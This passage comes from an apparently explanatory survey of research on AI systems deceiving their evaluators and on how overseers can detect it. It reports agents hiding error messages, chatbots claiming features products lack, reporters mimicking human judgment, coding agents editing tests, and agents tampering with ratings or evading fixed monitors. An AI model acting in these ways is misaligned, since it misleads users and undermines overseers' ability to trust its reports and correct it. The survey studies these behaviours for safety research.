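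| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, training favors a policy that hides errors. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 1.5, an example of deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop, because CUDA will almost certainly fail. But stopping leaves no CUDA output in the log, which a suspicious evaluator interprets as a hidden failure. Training therefore favors attempting the nearly hopeless installation with full logging. This reduces the evaluator's underestimate from 5.4 to 0 but loses the user 3.5, an example of overjustification. In experiments, agents trained on feedback from a simulated evaluator ended up with these policies.

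In a second example, the agent's task is to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for calculations. If NumPy installs successfully, no message appears unless the agent asks for a detailed log. When the simulated evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant success, the agent skipped NumPy. When the evaluator was only 10% sure, the agent printed a long log that the user didn't want.

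So evaluators can't safely always trust or always suspect a silent log, because the right way to read it depends on what the agent tends to do, and training changes that. An ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and the true dynamics would make no error on average. Knowing that the agent always hides failures, they would read every silent log as a failure and correctly value the policy at 3. The paper considers such an evaluator unrealistic. In practice, one might tell evaluators which tricks the agent has recently learned, but someone has to discover the tricks first.

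### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Another option is to leave the evaluator's beliefs alone and have the learning system take them into account. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tested this in the four cases above by giving the learner the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. The learner then found the best policy in three cases, but still hid errors in the one with even odds and 50% suspicion.

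That failure came from missing information. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two kinds of success. A learner can assign a very high value to success with suppressed messages and a low value to success without them, and still match all the feedback. The same ambiguity existed in the case with 90% suspicion, where the paper attributes the good result to luck. The feedback did determine the values in the NumPy example.

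*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes each event by the strength of a few features that matter to the evaluator, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". This is closer to how people think than the probabilities over whole sequences of states that it replaces. The evaluator gives each feature a value and scores what they see by the features they believe are present. If a learner's model includes the evaluators' mistaken belief that the robot hand was grasping the ball, the learner can attribute their approval to grasping and stop rewarding the pose in front of the camera.

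Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it allows the evaluator's values to be recovered. A model is complete if the true features of every possible event are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in various observations. If nothing else is known about the evaluator's values, this condition is also necessary.

Suppose the two features are grasping and hovering. An evaluator gives a clear video of a grasp a score of 10. They give a blurred video a score of 4 because they think it is equally likely to show a grasp or hovering. If h is the value they place on hovering, then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × h = 4, so h = −2, even though they never recognized hovering in any video. If they mistook every video of hovering for a grasp, no amount of feedback would reveal what they think of hovering.

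The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many videos, as long as the learner correctly models what they believed. But small mistakes about those beliefs can matter. If the learner assumed that the evaluator gave a grasp a probability of 0.6 in the blurred video, it would infer a value of −5 for hovering. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but how small they must be depends on the case.

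Nobody has a list of the features that a real person uses. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. One way to meet the second requirement is to find features that can be translated into the person's own with a linear formula that also fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. The two requirements also seem to conflict, because a longer list of features is more likely to include what the person cares about, but determining a value for each feature then takes a wider variety of observations.

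### Giving a monitor the full record

Li and colleagues object that hand-written models of belief don't carry over to open-ended work in ordinary language. They try to remove the blind spot by having a second AI model, the monitor, read everything the agent did. The monitor must name the deceptive behaviour, quote the evidence and explain how the evidence supports the accusation. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation. If the verifier upholds it, the agent loses reward; otherwise the monitor does. Both the agent and the monitor keep learning.

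In one test, an agent answered questions with a search tool and could also use a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Ordinary training rewarded only the final answer. The table gives the results for the language model Qwen3-8B. The methods that used monitors started from an agent that ordinary training had already made deceptive.

| Training | Correct without the forbidden tool | Used the forbidden tool |
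|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 35.1% | 37.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a critique | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Monitor that keeps learning | 47.4% | 0.0% |

The fixed monitors caught simple deception at first, but the agents then found wording that got past them, and training reinforced it. The learning monitor kept up with the agents even when it was a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The verifier's simplest check was whether the quoted evidence appeared in the record. Without this check, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's false claims, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time.

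In another test, a user questioned agents playing professionals with something to hide. Training for task success reduced Qwen3-8B's deception rate from 69% to 31% in this test, although Li and colleagues write that such training drives deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks. The learning monitor brought the model's rate down to 7%. A language model judged these cases and agreed with human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 480.

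A monitor of this kind can find a suppressed error message because the record includes the command that suppressed it. It helps less in the reservoir case, where the overseer is wrong about what plan B will cause and will still approve it even if the agent describes it fully.

### Forecasts that the agent can influence

An evaluator who has to forecast consequences often relies on the agent for information. *RLHS* deals with this situation. A person talks to an AI adviser, then acts, and only later finds out how things went. RLHF normally collects the rating at the end of the conversation, so it measures what the paper calls foresight value:

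foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s).

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, b(s) is the probability the person assigns to s after the conversation, and U(s) is how well things will go for them if s is true. An adviser can raise this sum by giving good advice, which leads the person to act better and so raises U. It can also raise the sum by making the person too optimistic, which changes b.

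Hindsight value replaces the person's belief with the probabilities P(s) of a separate simulator:

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s).

Before giving a rating, the evaluator sees a simulation of what the person would probably do and what would follow. The paper calls this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

The researchers tested it on chatbots that advised customers on choosing a restaurant, an online course or a product from an online shop. The customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three options. Only the chatbot could see a table with eight features of each option, some marked as unspecified. True utility was −1 if the customer chose an option that failed the requirement and 0 if they chose nothing. If the option met the requirement, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid.

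The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, gave the feedback and simulated the outcomes. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated 1,200 test cases. In the "partial hindsight" version, the simulated customer learned only about the product they had bought.

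The table gives the shop results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are two common training methods. PPO has the chatbot produce new answers during training and scores them with a learned reward model, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
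| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. A utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their one requirement. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet most gave the chatbot the top rating. The chatbots had learned to claim features the products lacked. With Llama-3-8B, satisfaction also rose and utility fell in the restaurant and course tasks, and hindsight feedback improved utility there too.

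The effects spread beyond shopping. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a set of tests for false statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on the shop task with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training on it with hindsight.

### The study with human customers

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who played shoppers in ten scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

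| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings barely differ, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a shopper's first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the shopper did. The shoppers withdrew their approval in the second ratings, once they knew the outcome, which shows that their values were sound.

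All the training feedback came from language models, so the comparison also depends on how closely those models imitate people. In a separate check covering ten scenarios, the simulated customer always agreed with the majority of 30 people about which of two shops was better, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The shoppers were assigned their requirements and weren't spending their own money, which may have made them easier to mislead than real customers.

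These experiments are an easier test of forecasting than they may appear. A television's resolution is a fact about the present, and the consequences of buying the wrong television are obvious, so a customer who could read the chatbot's table would have needed no simulation. The shoppers' mistake was therefore closer to not knowing a present fact than to misjudging what would follow from it. The results are strong evidence that training on first impressions rewards false claims, but weaker evidence that simulated outcomes can correct a person's beliefs about cause and effect.

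### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

According to *RLHS*, a simulator can help even if it makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the agent tells the person, so the agent has no incentive to distort the prediction. The result with the chatbot's own model as simulator supports this. True utility rose from −0.71 to 0.12, even though that model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model.

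Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, and buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot falsely promises 8K, the customer might become 90% sure of it, so the foresight value of the purchase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A poor simulator gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, whatever the chatbot said. The hindsight value of the purchase is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than buying nothing. The simulator therefore still discourages the lie, even though its estimate is 30 percentage points too high.

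If the simulator gave a 60% chance, the purchase would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would again reward the chatbot for selling the television. So independence removes the incentive to mislead the evaluator, but not the one to exploit the simulator's existing mistakes. A chatbot can learn by trial and error which products the simulator overrates and recommend those, just as the agent in the imitation of Doom learned to make fireballs disappear.

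The argument therefore depends on the simulator ranking the relevant choices roughly correctly, and on nothing the agent produces reaching the simulator. When the simulator is a language model, the researchers suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. This is easy in a shop with a table of product features, but harder when the simulator has to assess the agent's own output, such as a plan for running a reservoir or a large change to a company's software. A simulator that reads the agent's description of the plan may accept the same false claims that would have misled a person.

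Partial hindsight also leaves the customer ignorant of the options they didn't choose. In one case, a chatbot trained on partial hindsight told a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got the racks they wanted and knew of no reason to complain, so the feedback didn't reflect that their utility was only 770/950, or 0.81, out of a possible 1.

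The simulation must also run long enough to include the harm. The paper proves that if the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the part they miss can change a comparison by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls below 1 after 458 steps. It covers only what happens after the simulation ends, not the simulator's own errors. Using real outcomes would avoid those errors, but waiting for them is often too slow or dangerous, and rewarding them can also reinforce strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

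### When only the agent can foresee the consequences

In Tong's warehouse, only the robot knows that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the operator allows a retrieval that is really worth −840. Better judgement would not help her, so the useful question is how she can learn what the robot knows.

Tong models this as a game in which the robot can either act or ask. If it acts, the operator can't intervene. If it asks, she can let the retrieval go ahead or stop it, but asking carries a penalty of 100 for lost time. The robot knows whether the rack is sound but not how much she cares about accidents, and it puts the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval at 50%.

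Suppose first that the operator treats a request as routine and learns nothing from it. She would stop the retrieval only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Her estimate is 30%, so she would let it go ahead. The robot can predict this, so it proceeds without asking to save the cost of a request, and the stack falls.

Now suppose the robot and the operator both know that the robot asks only when the rack is hazardous. When it asks, she can infer that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop the retrieval is above 100/840, or about 12%. Compared with never asking, this arrangement adds 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. Her initial estimate of the hazard no longer affects whether the robot should ask.

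This suggests that an overseer who can't inspect the situation should treat the agent's request for review as evidence, and stop by default when it arrives, even if the proposal looks fine. This policy works only if requests are rare enough to carry information. If the robot asked before every retrieval, the operator would be left with her original 30%, and she would allow the hazardous ones. Developers who make an agent seek approval for everything may therefore make each request less useful.

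The operator could also learn from experience. Retrievals from a hazardous rack topple the stack or drop an item 90% of the time, and those from a sound rack never do, so she would probably know after one accident. She can learn from a request without an accident if she takes the first one seriously. If she only adjusts her beliefs after the current retrieval, the first request comes too late to prevent harm but makes later requests effective.

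This depends on the robot and the operator sharing the same reward. Tong's robot loses as much reward from an accident as she does, and it fails to warn her only because it predicts that she will ignore the warning. An agent trained to get its retrievals approved would instead have reason to stay quiet because a request might lead her to stop the retrieval. If she still took the absence of a request to mean that the rack was sound, she would be making the same mistake as the evaluator who trusts a log because it shows no errors. She would then need a way to get truthful answers from an agent that is more likely to get approval when she doesn't know the rack's condition.

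## Getting the agent to report what the overseer does not know

The warehouse operator's problem is getting an agent to report what only it knows. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its best-known example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group looking for training methods that would keep working however capable AI systems became.

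### The diamond vault

In the example, an AI system protects a diamond by running a vault with so many sensors and machines that no person could operate it well. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Its planner searches many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage would look good to a human evaluator.

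Some of these sequences stop a robber at the door. Others let the robber leave with the diamond but put a fake in its place, or make the camera show a false picture. The predicted footage looks just as good in those cases, so the planner does not rule them out. The evaluator wants the diamond to be safe and is wrong only about what the footage means, like the people who watched the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object.

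The predictor doesn't make this mistake. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a swap, it has to account for the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a third part that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter is honest, the evaluator can reject a bad plan without understanding how the trick works. More cameras might also help for a while, but the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against tricks by the security system itself.

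An honest reporter can give the overseer correct information only where the predictor is right. In many of the earlier cases of model exploitation, the agent itself planned with the flawed model. If the reservoir agent also believed that plan B had a flood risk of 0.1%, it would honestly report that the plan was safe.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about simple situations where people are sure of the answer, reward correct answers, and hope it stays honest in situations people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce.

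They suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables that uses the observed variables to compute probabilities for the rest. The two networks may contain different variables. The predictor's might represent what is at every point in space, while the human's represents whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

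The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into the human's terms. It reads the diamond's position from the predictor's network and checks whether that position is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
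|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A robber swaps in a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only on the perfect fake, which can't appear in the training data with a correct label because nobody watching can tell that it is a fake. Adding a million more examples of the first two cases would leave the reporters' scores equal.

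If evaluators sometimes label a fake as real, training favours the human simulator. For example, if 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong in this way, the human simulator matches all 1,000 and the direct translator matches 990.

Asking the human simulator questions does not protect the evaluator, because it answers "yes" whenever the footage would have convinced them anyway. Asking could even do harm if the evaluator takes the answer as independent confirmation.

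### Getting better labels

One could try to label some of the hard cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, deliberately fools the observers, and then labels the result. If the operator hacks the camera in a way the observers didn't think of, a reporter that answers as the observers would will be wrong and score worse.

But a reporter could instead simulate a very careful person who checks for all one hundred hacks. It would get a perfect score in training but still miss a hack that relied on physics no human knows.

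AI assistants might teach people this physics, for instance through debates between AI systems. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work well and are honest. But gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network to reduce its errors, may give the predictor some knowledge using less computation than any process that people can follow. With a fixed amount of computation, the predictor could then still know more than even the best-advised human. ARC suspected that better data alone can't solve the problem, and that training must also take account of how the reporter arrives at its answers.

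### Penalizing the human simulator

A penalty on complexity might rule out the human simulator in favour of the direct translator, but it may fail when the predictor is very large. The simulator needs a full copy of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. That dictionary may grow with the predictor, but the copy of human reasoning stays the same size, so beyond some point the simulator would be simpler.

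Another proposal is to penalize reporters that draw on late stages of the predictor's calculation. If the predictor processes events in order, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, while the human simulator needs the finished footage.

This fails if the robber first disables the camera and then steals the diamond only if the theft will go unnoticed. Once the camera is disabled, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will steal it is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either what the human will believe or whether the diamond is safe will say "safe", and it will be faster than the direct translator.

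Evaluators could also compare answers across situations. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but the robber leaves a visible clue in only one. A human simulator reports tampering only where the clue is visible, which looks suspicious when evaluators see both answers together.

Training against consistency checks may produce a reporter that gives whatever answers pass them instead of translating honestly. The computation this takes depends mainly on which checks people can apply, so with a large enough predictor it may be less than honest translation requires. Christiano and colleagues call this argument about computation "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might succeed.

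In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples already listed, and ARC described a new counterexample for each main family of winners.

One winning proposal would penalize a reporter whose answer changes sharply when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber commits a series of thefts, each time putting a false picture in front of the camera a little faster. Once the picture goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays the same. But the only available measure of how much the world has changed is the predictor's internal state. If that state resembles a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters it but represents a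 large change in the world, so the direct translator's answer may be the one that jumps.

These counterexamples describe worlds that could exist, and ARC rejects a method if it fails in any of them. They don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method would work even in the worst case.

### The impossibility theorem

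*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from causes to effects. The diagram's variables include facts about the world, the agent's decision and the agent's reward. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

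One example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. In a diagram of this system, arrows run from the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed to the agent's answer. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no record of it and so can't base the reward on it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

One diagram represents the real world and another represents the agent's beliefs. Let o be what the agent observes and Pr_A the probabilities according to its beliefs. When someone asks for the value of a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

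Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′.

An honest answer is the agent's best guess, while a truthful answer is one that is correct. If a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time, the referee's calls are always honest, but they aren't truthful when the linesman is wrong.

This kind of honesty gives an overseer limited protection. An agent that knows plan B has a 10% flood risk can honestly answer "no" when asked whether the valley will flood, because no flood is the likelier outcome. In the warehouse, a robot that sees a 40% chance of a hazard can honestly call the rack sound, even though the retrieval then has an expected value of 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 840 = −78. In these cases the overseer should ask for a probability, but the definition of honesty doesn't cover answers of that kind.

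Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers who could always recognize the truth would therefore encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers. Real developers have to use an evaluator, either a person or an automated system. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

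An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The first main result is that if the evaluator makes such a mistake, every agent that earns the highest possible expected reward in training is dishonest. Such an agent is called an "evaluation simulator", a more general name for the human simulator.

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 cases from camera footage and mistakes a fake diamond for a real one in 20 of them. If the agent can detect fakes from a weight sensor, it can predict these mistakes. It then scores 1,000 by copying them and 980 by being honest. If the evaluator instead mislabels 20 cases at random, the agent cannot predict which ones, so honest answers still score best on average. Removing predictable errors from training labels therefore matters more than removing random ones. Real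 training seldom reaches a perfect score, though, so a few predictable errors might not be enough to make a network dishonest.

The second result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then both earn full reward in training. A training method that is "indifferent" between agents that earn full reward may produce the simulator, so it cannot guarantee an honest agent.

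### What the theorem leaves open

The proof relies mostly on the definition of indifference. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem then follows almost directly, because both agents get full reward. This result gives developers a clear goal, which is to find a reason to expect one agent rather than the other.

Access to internals could provide such a reason. The theorem covers training that scores only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a method that inspects how the network produces its answers and penalizes the wrong process. The earlier counterexamples show that such a penalty is hard to design, but they don't prove it's impossible.

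Knowledge of how networks generalize could also help. Gradient descent isn't equally likely to find every network with a perfect score, and it may favour direct translation in the cases that matter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use such a tendency. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model how good the oversight is, and then asks it to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. This works if the model extrapolates towards the truth, but a model that had learned to satisfy the best evaluator it was trained under would have done equally well in training.

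The theorem also gives no probabilities. "May produce" could mean one training run in a million or nearly all of them, and an overseer might accept a one-in-a-million risk. Estimating this probability would require experiments, and Friedl and colleagues call for more.

The theorem assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for the agent. This makes the problem easier than the real one. Christiano and colleagues saw a mismatch between the agent's variables and the developers' as a central part of the difficulty.

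### Early experiments on reading a model's knowledge

Most experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes several early signs that models contain information that their outputs don't reveal. For example, Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that these numbers can help predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading.

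In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that made systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers often recovered the correct knowledge regardless of the model's final answer.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests closer to the vault example. In one, short computer programs describe a protector and a robber acting on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the list's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs, the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. For example, the robber may leave an equally hard rock while other code falsifies the shine and the description.

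The overseer has 5,000 trusted programs, in which tampering never happens, and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements are positive in half of the untrusted programs, and a fifth of those positives are fake, but the overseer doesn't know which. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that can tell real positives from fake ones.

When measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them. In one method, Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize these cases of failed tampering, then applied it where all the measurements agreed. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but none matched a model trained on the true answers.

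Another dataset contains stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor, for instance with a fake bank website. A model trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the necessary information was available. But probes trained only on trusted stories, which were easy cases with correct labels, did significantly worse than guessing because they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real successes.

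On a third dataset, where the task is to judge whether a function that passes its tests is correct, the new methods did worse than the simple baselines. These experiments used small models with at most 7 billion parameters.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a more general approach, using detectors that flag cases where a model's internal features differ substantially from those seen in training. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

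### Test tampering by coding agents

A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing its program is a practical case of measurement tampering. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by the language model Qwen3-8B. They trained a monitor to recognize cheating from the model's internal states while it wrote and from features of the finished files. Given a cheating attempt and an honest one at the same problem, the monitor scored the cheating one higher 99.7% of the time.

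Training the monitors on failed attempts to cheat was important here too. In problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognizing attempts to cheat (guessing would score 0.5). Monitors trained on all attempts scored between 0.96 and 0.998.

Jiang and colleagues then used the monitor's score as a penalty in further training. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. Detection stayed accurate in these runs, although training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

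These results are much better than those from 2023, but the task was easier in an important way because the labels came from another AI model that could compare the original tests with the final ones and see the results of running the code. In the problems with editable tests, 98% of the cheating attempts changed the tests, which anyone comparing the files could see. The monitor therefore learned from an overseer that could detect the cheating. It is fast and takes little compute to detect known kinds of cheating this way, but the results are weak evidence about cheating that nobody can label.

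### Searching for the truth without labels

If nobody can supply correct labels, one can look for something inside the network that behaves like truth. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced a method that pairs each claim with the answers "yes" and "no", then searches for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Truth has this property because exactly one of the two answers is right.

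But so do a particular person's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can track whether a character mentioned in the text agrees with the claim. This is very close to finding the human simulator instead of the direct translator.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and several newer ones. One task was to tell correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones. When the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On claims by politicians and other public figures, nearly all the methods tracked a claim's political leaning more closely than whether it was accurate, even when the question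 was about accuracy.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the same limit with a deliberately impossible task. Its method had to identify which of two poems a person preferred, where the person simply liked poems that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with good poetry. This kind of search finds ideas that are prominent in the model, and a fact the overseer doesn't know may not be one of them.

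Canavan and colleagues also tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. An overseer usually has many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Surprisingly, a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, though only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Even at 0.87, a randomly chosen harmful sequence would look safer than a randomly chosen safe one about one time in eight.

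Canavan and colleagues could calculate these scores because they had the true labels. An overseer who needs such a method doesn't have them, so the method could fail unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

### Models that deny what they know

Another way to get true labels is to train a model to hide something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One family wrote replies that suited a female user but claimed not to know the user's gender. In every setting, the best technique was for the auditor to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model complete it, without looking inside the model. The completion often revealed the secret.

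In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked whether lie detectors work on models like these. A model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise, and they found little evidence that most existing test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One uses feminine endings in a French translation because it believes the user is a woman, but denies knowing her gender when she asks.

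The detectors tested were an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's next words, and two probes. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The two probes and the word-probability classifier | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
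| Judge that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

When the researchers simply instructed models to lie, detection improved with model capability across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The probes and the classifier did far worse when training had instilled the lie, which is closer to the case that worries an overseer, so this trend may not mean that the problem gets easier as models improve. The best of them, at 0.65, would be hard to use if lies were rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers were lies and it was equally accurate on both kinds of answer, it would catch six or seven lies and falsely flag about 350 honest answers.

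The judge's 0.82 comes partly from how Cooney and colleagues chose their models. They could only include models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning. Any test of this kind is circular in the same way, because researchers have to detect a belief before they can confirm that a model is lying about it. The test would never include a model whose knowledge shows up nowhere that people can read, although an overseer would most need to question such a model.

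## Rewarding predicted consequences or observed outcomes

An overseer who cannot get the truth from an agent can reward an action for the consequences they expect it to have. This is called foresight feedback, and it lets the agent exploit errors in the overseer's world model. The overseer can instead wait and reward the outcomes they later observe, which is called hindsight feedback, but this gives the agent a reason to interfere with the observations.

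The misinformed overseer at the reservoir could run into either problem. If they reward forecasts, plan B scores 4.9, more than plan A's 3.9. If they reward results over many years, plan B averages −5 and the agent drops it. But if the overseer learns of floods only from a downstream gauge that the agent can disable, then disabling the gauge and following plan B scores 5, more than any plan that leaves the gauge working.

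### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed a version of foresight feedback in 2014, in which an "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it plays the move that its overseer would think best, which may not be the move most likely to win.

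The agent therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both it and the overseer. This limits what the agent can achieve, but Christiano expected it to make mistakes less dangerous. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a careless agent, whereas a badly specified goal could produce an agent that works against its user. He also saw that an agent maximizing approval ratings might still exploit the overseer's errors by finding actions that the overseer rates highly because they do not understand them.

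The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the overseer knows whether a bridge is about to collapse, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. If the overseer would instead rate driving onto a bridge that is about to collapse at −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes a detour rated at 0.

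### Separating the rating from the action

An agent can also tamper with the overseer's ratings after the overseer gives them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a way to remove the incentive to do this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

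Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer rates at 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent receives ratings for the actions it takes, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1. If the agent instead chooses the action it takes independently of the action it asks the overseer to rate, and tampers half the time, the extra 10 arrives equally often whichever action it asks about. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the difference between them is still 1, which is the overseer's real preference.

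This works only if tampering raises all ratings equally. If an action raised only its own rating, the agent would still have an incentive to take it. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The return is the true reward from the apples.

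| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
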